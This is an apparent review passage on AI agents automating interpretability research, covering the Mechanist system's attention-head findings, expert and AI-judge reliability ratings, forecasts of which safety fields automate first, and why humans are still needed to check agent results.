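*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system that attempts the whole research process, with separate agents to propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify the results and decide what to revise. In Pythia-1B, the system found an attention head that helps the model report what another person believes. Disabling the head cut accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34% but hardly affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. The system then found similar heads in OLMo, a different family of models. Human researchers have often skipped this kind of replication, and if agents can do it easily, they will weaken one of the main objections to catalogues.

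Wang, Fang and colleagues also gave the system claims from 16 papers, without the papers, and asked it to test them. Three human experts rated its reliability between 83% and 92% on four aspects, including experimental design and analysis, but the average on safety topics was 67%. AI judges saw smaller differences between this system and its competitors than the experts did, perhaps because the experts were better at noticing subtle errors of method. Wang, Fang and colleagues recommend that people continue to set the goals and the criteria for success.

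Better agents won't necessarily use interpretability tools more. Barez and colleagues report that tools such as activation oracles have not yet clearly helped interpretability agents, and that agents can investigate a model using only its behaviour. If this continues, a team could spend 30 weeks developing a tool that its agents don't need.

Forecasters disagree about how easy it is to check automated interpretability research. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* (2026) ranks mechanistic interpretability second among the safety fields most likely to be automated. It gives the field five out of five for feedback quality, mainly because researchers can test a steering method by looking at a model's output. An earlier forecast gave interpretability 3.9 out of 10 for feedback and expected most areas of capabilities research to speed up first. Both scores are largely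 personal judgements. The higher score makes sense for improving existing methods, but its author expects new methods to need human insight. A commenter thought all the safety fields would be automated at about the same time, once AI can do broad exploratory research.

The lower score seems more accurate for claims about mechanisms. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that agents' results can vary a lot between runs, and that there is often no known correct explanation to compare them with. Agents can do some of the checking. In one study, agents that examined the code and data behind interpretability research agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time. But a person still has to resolve the disagreements and catch any errors that the research agents and checking agents share.

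OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar shift in AI research generally. In September, the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. It expects that researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and that these tasks will become the bottleneck. Checking the agents' results will probably be one of those tasks in interpretability, which is another reason to keep some well-understood networks as tests.
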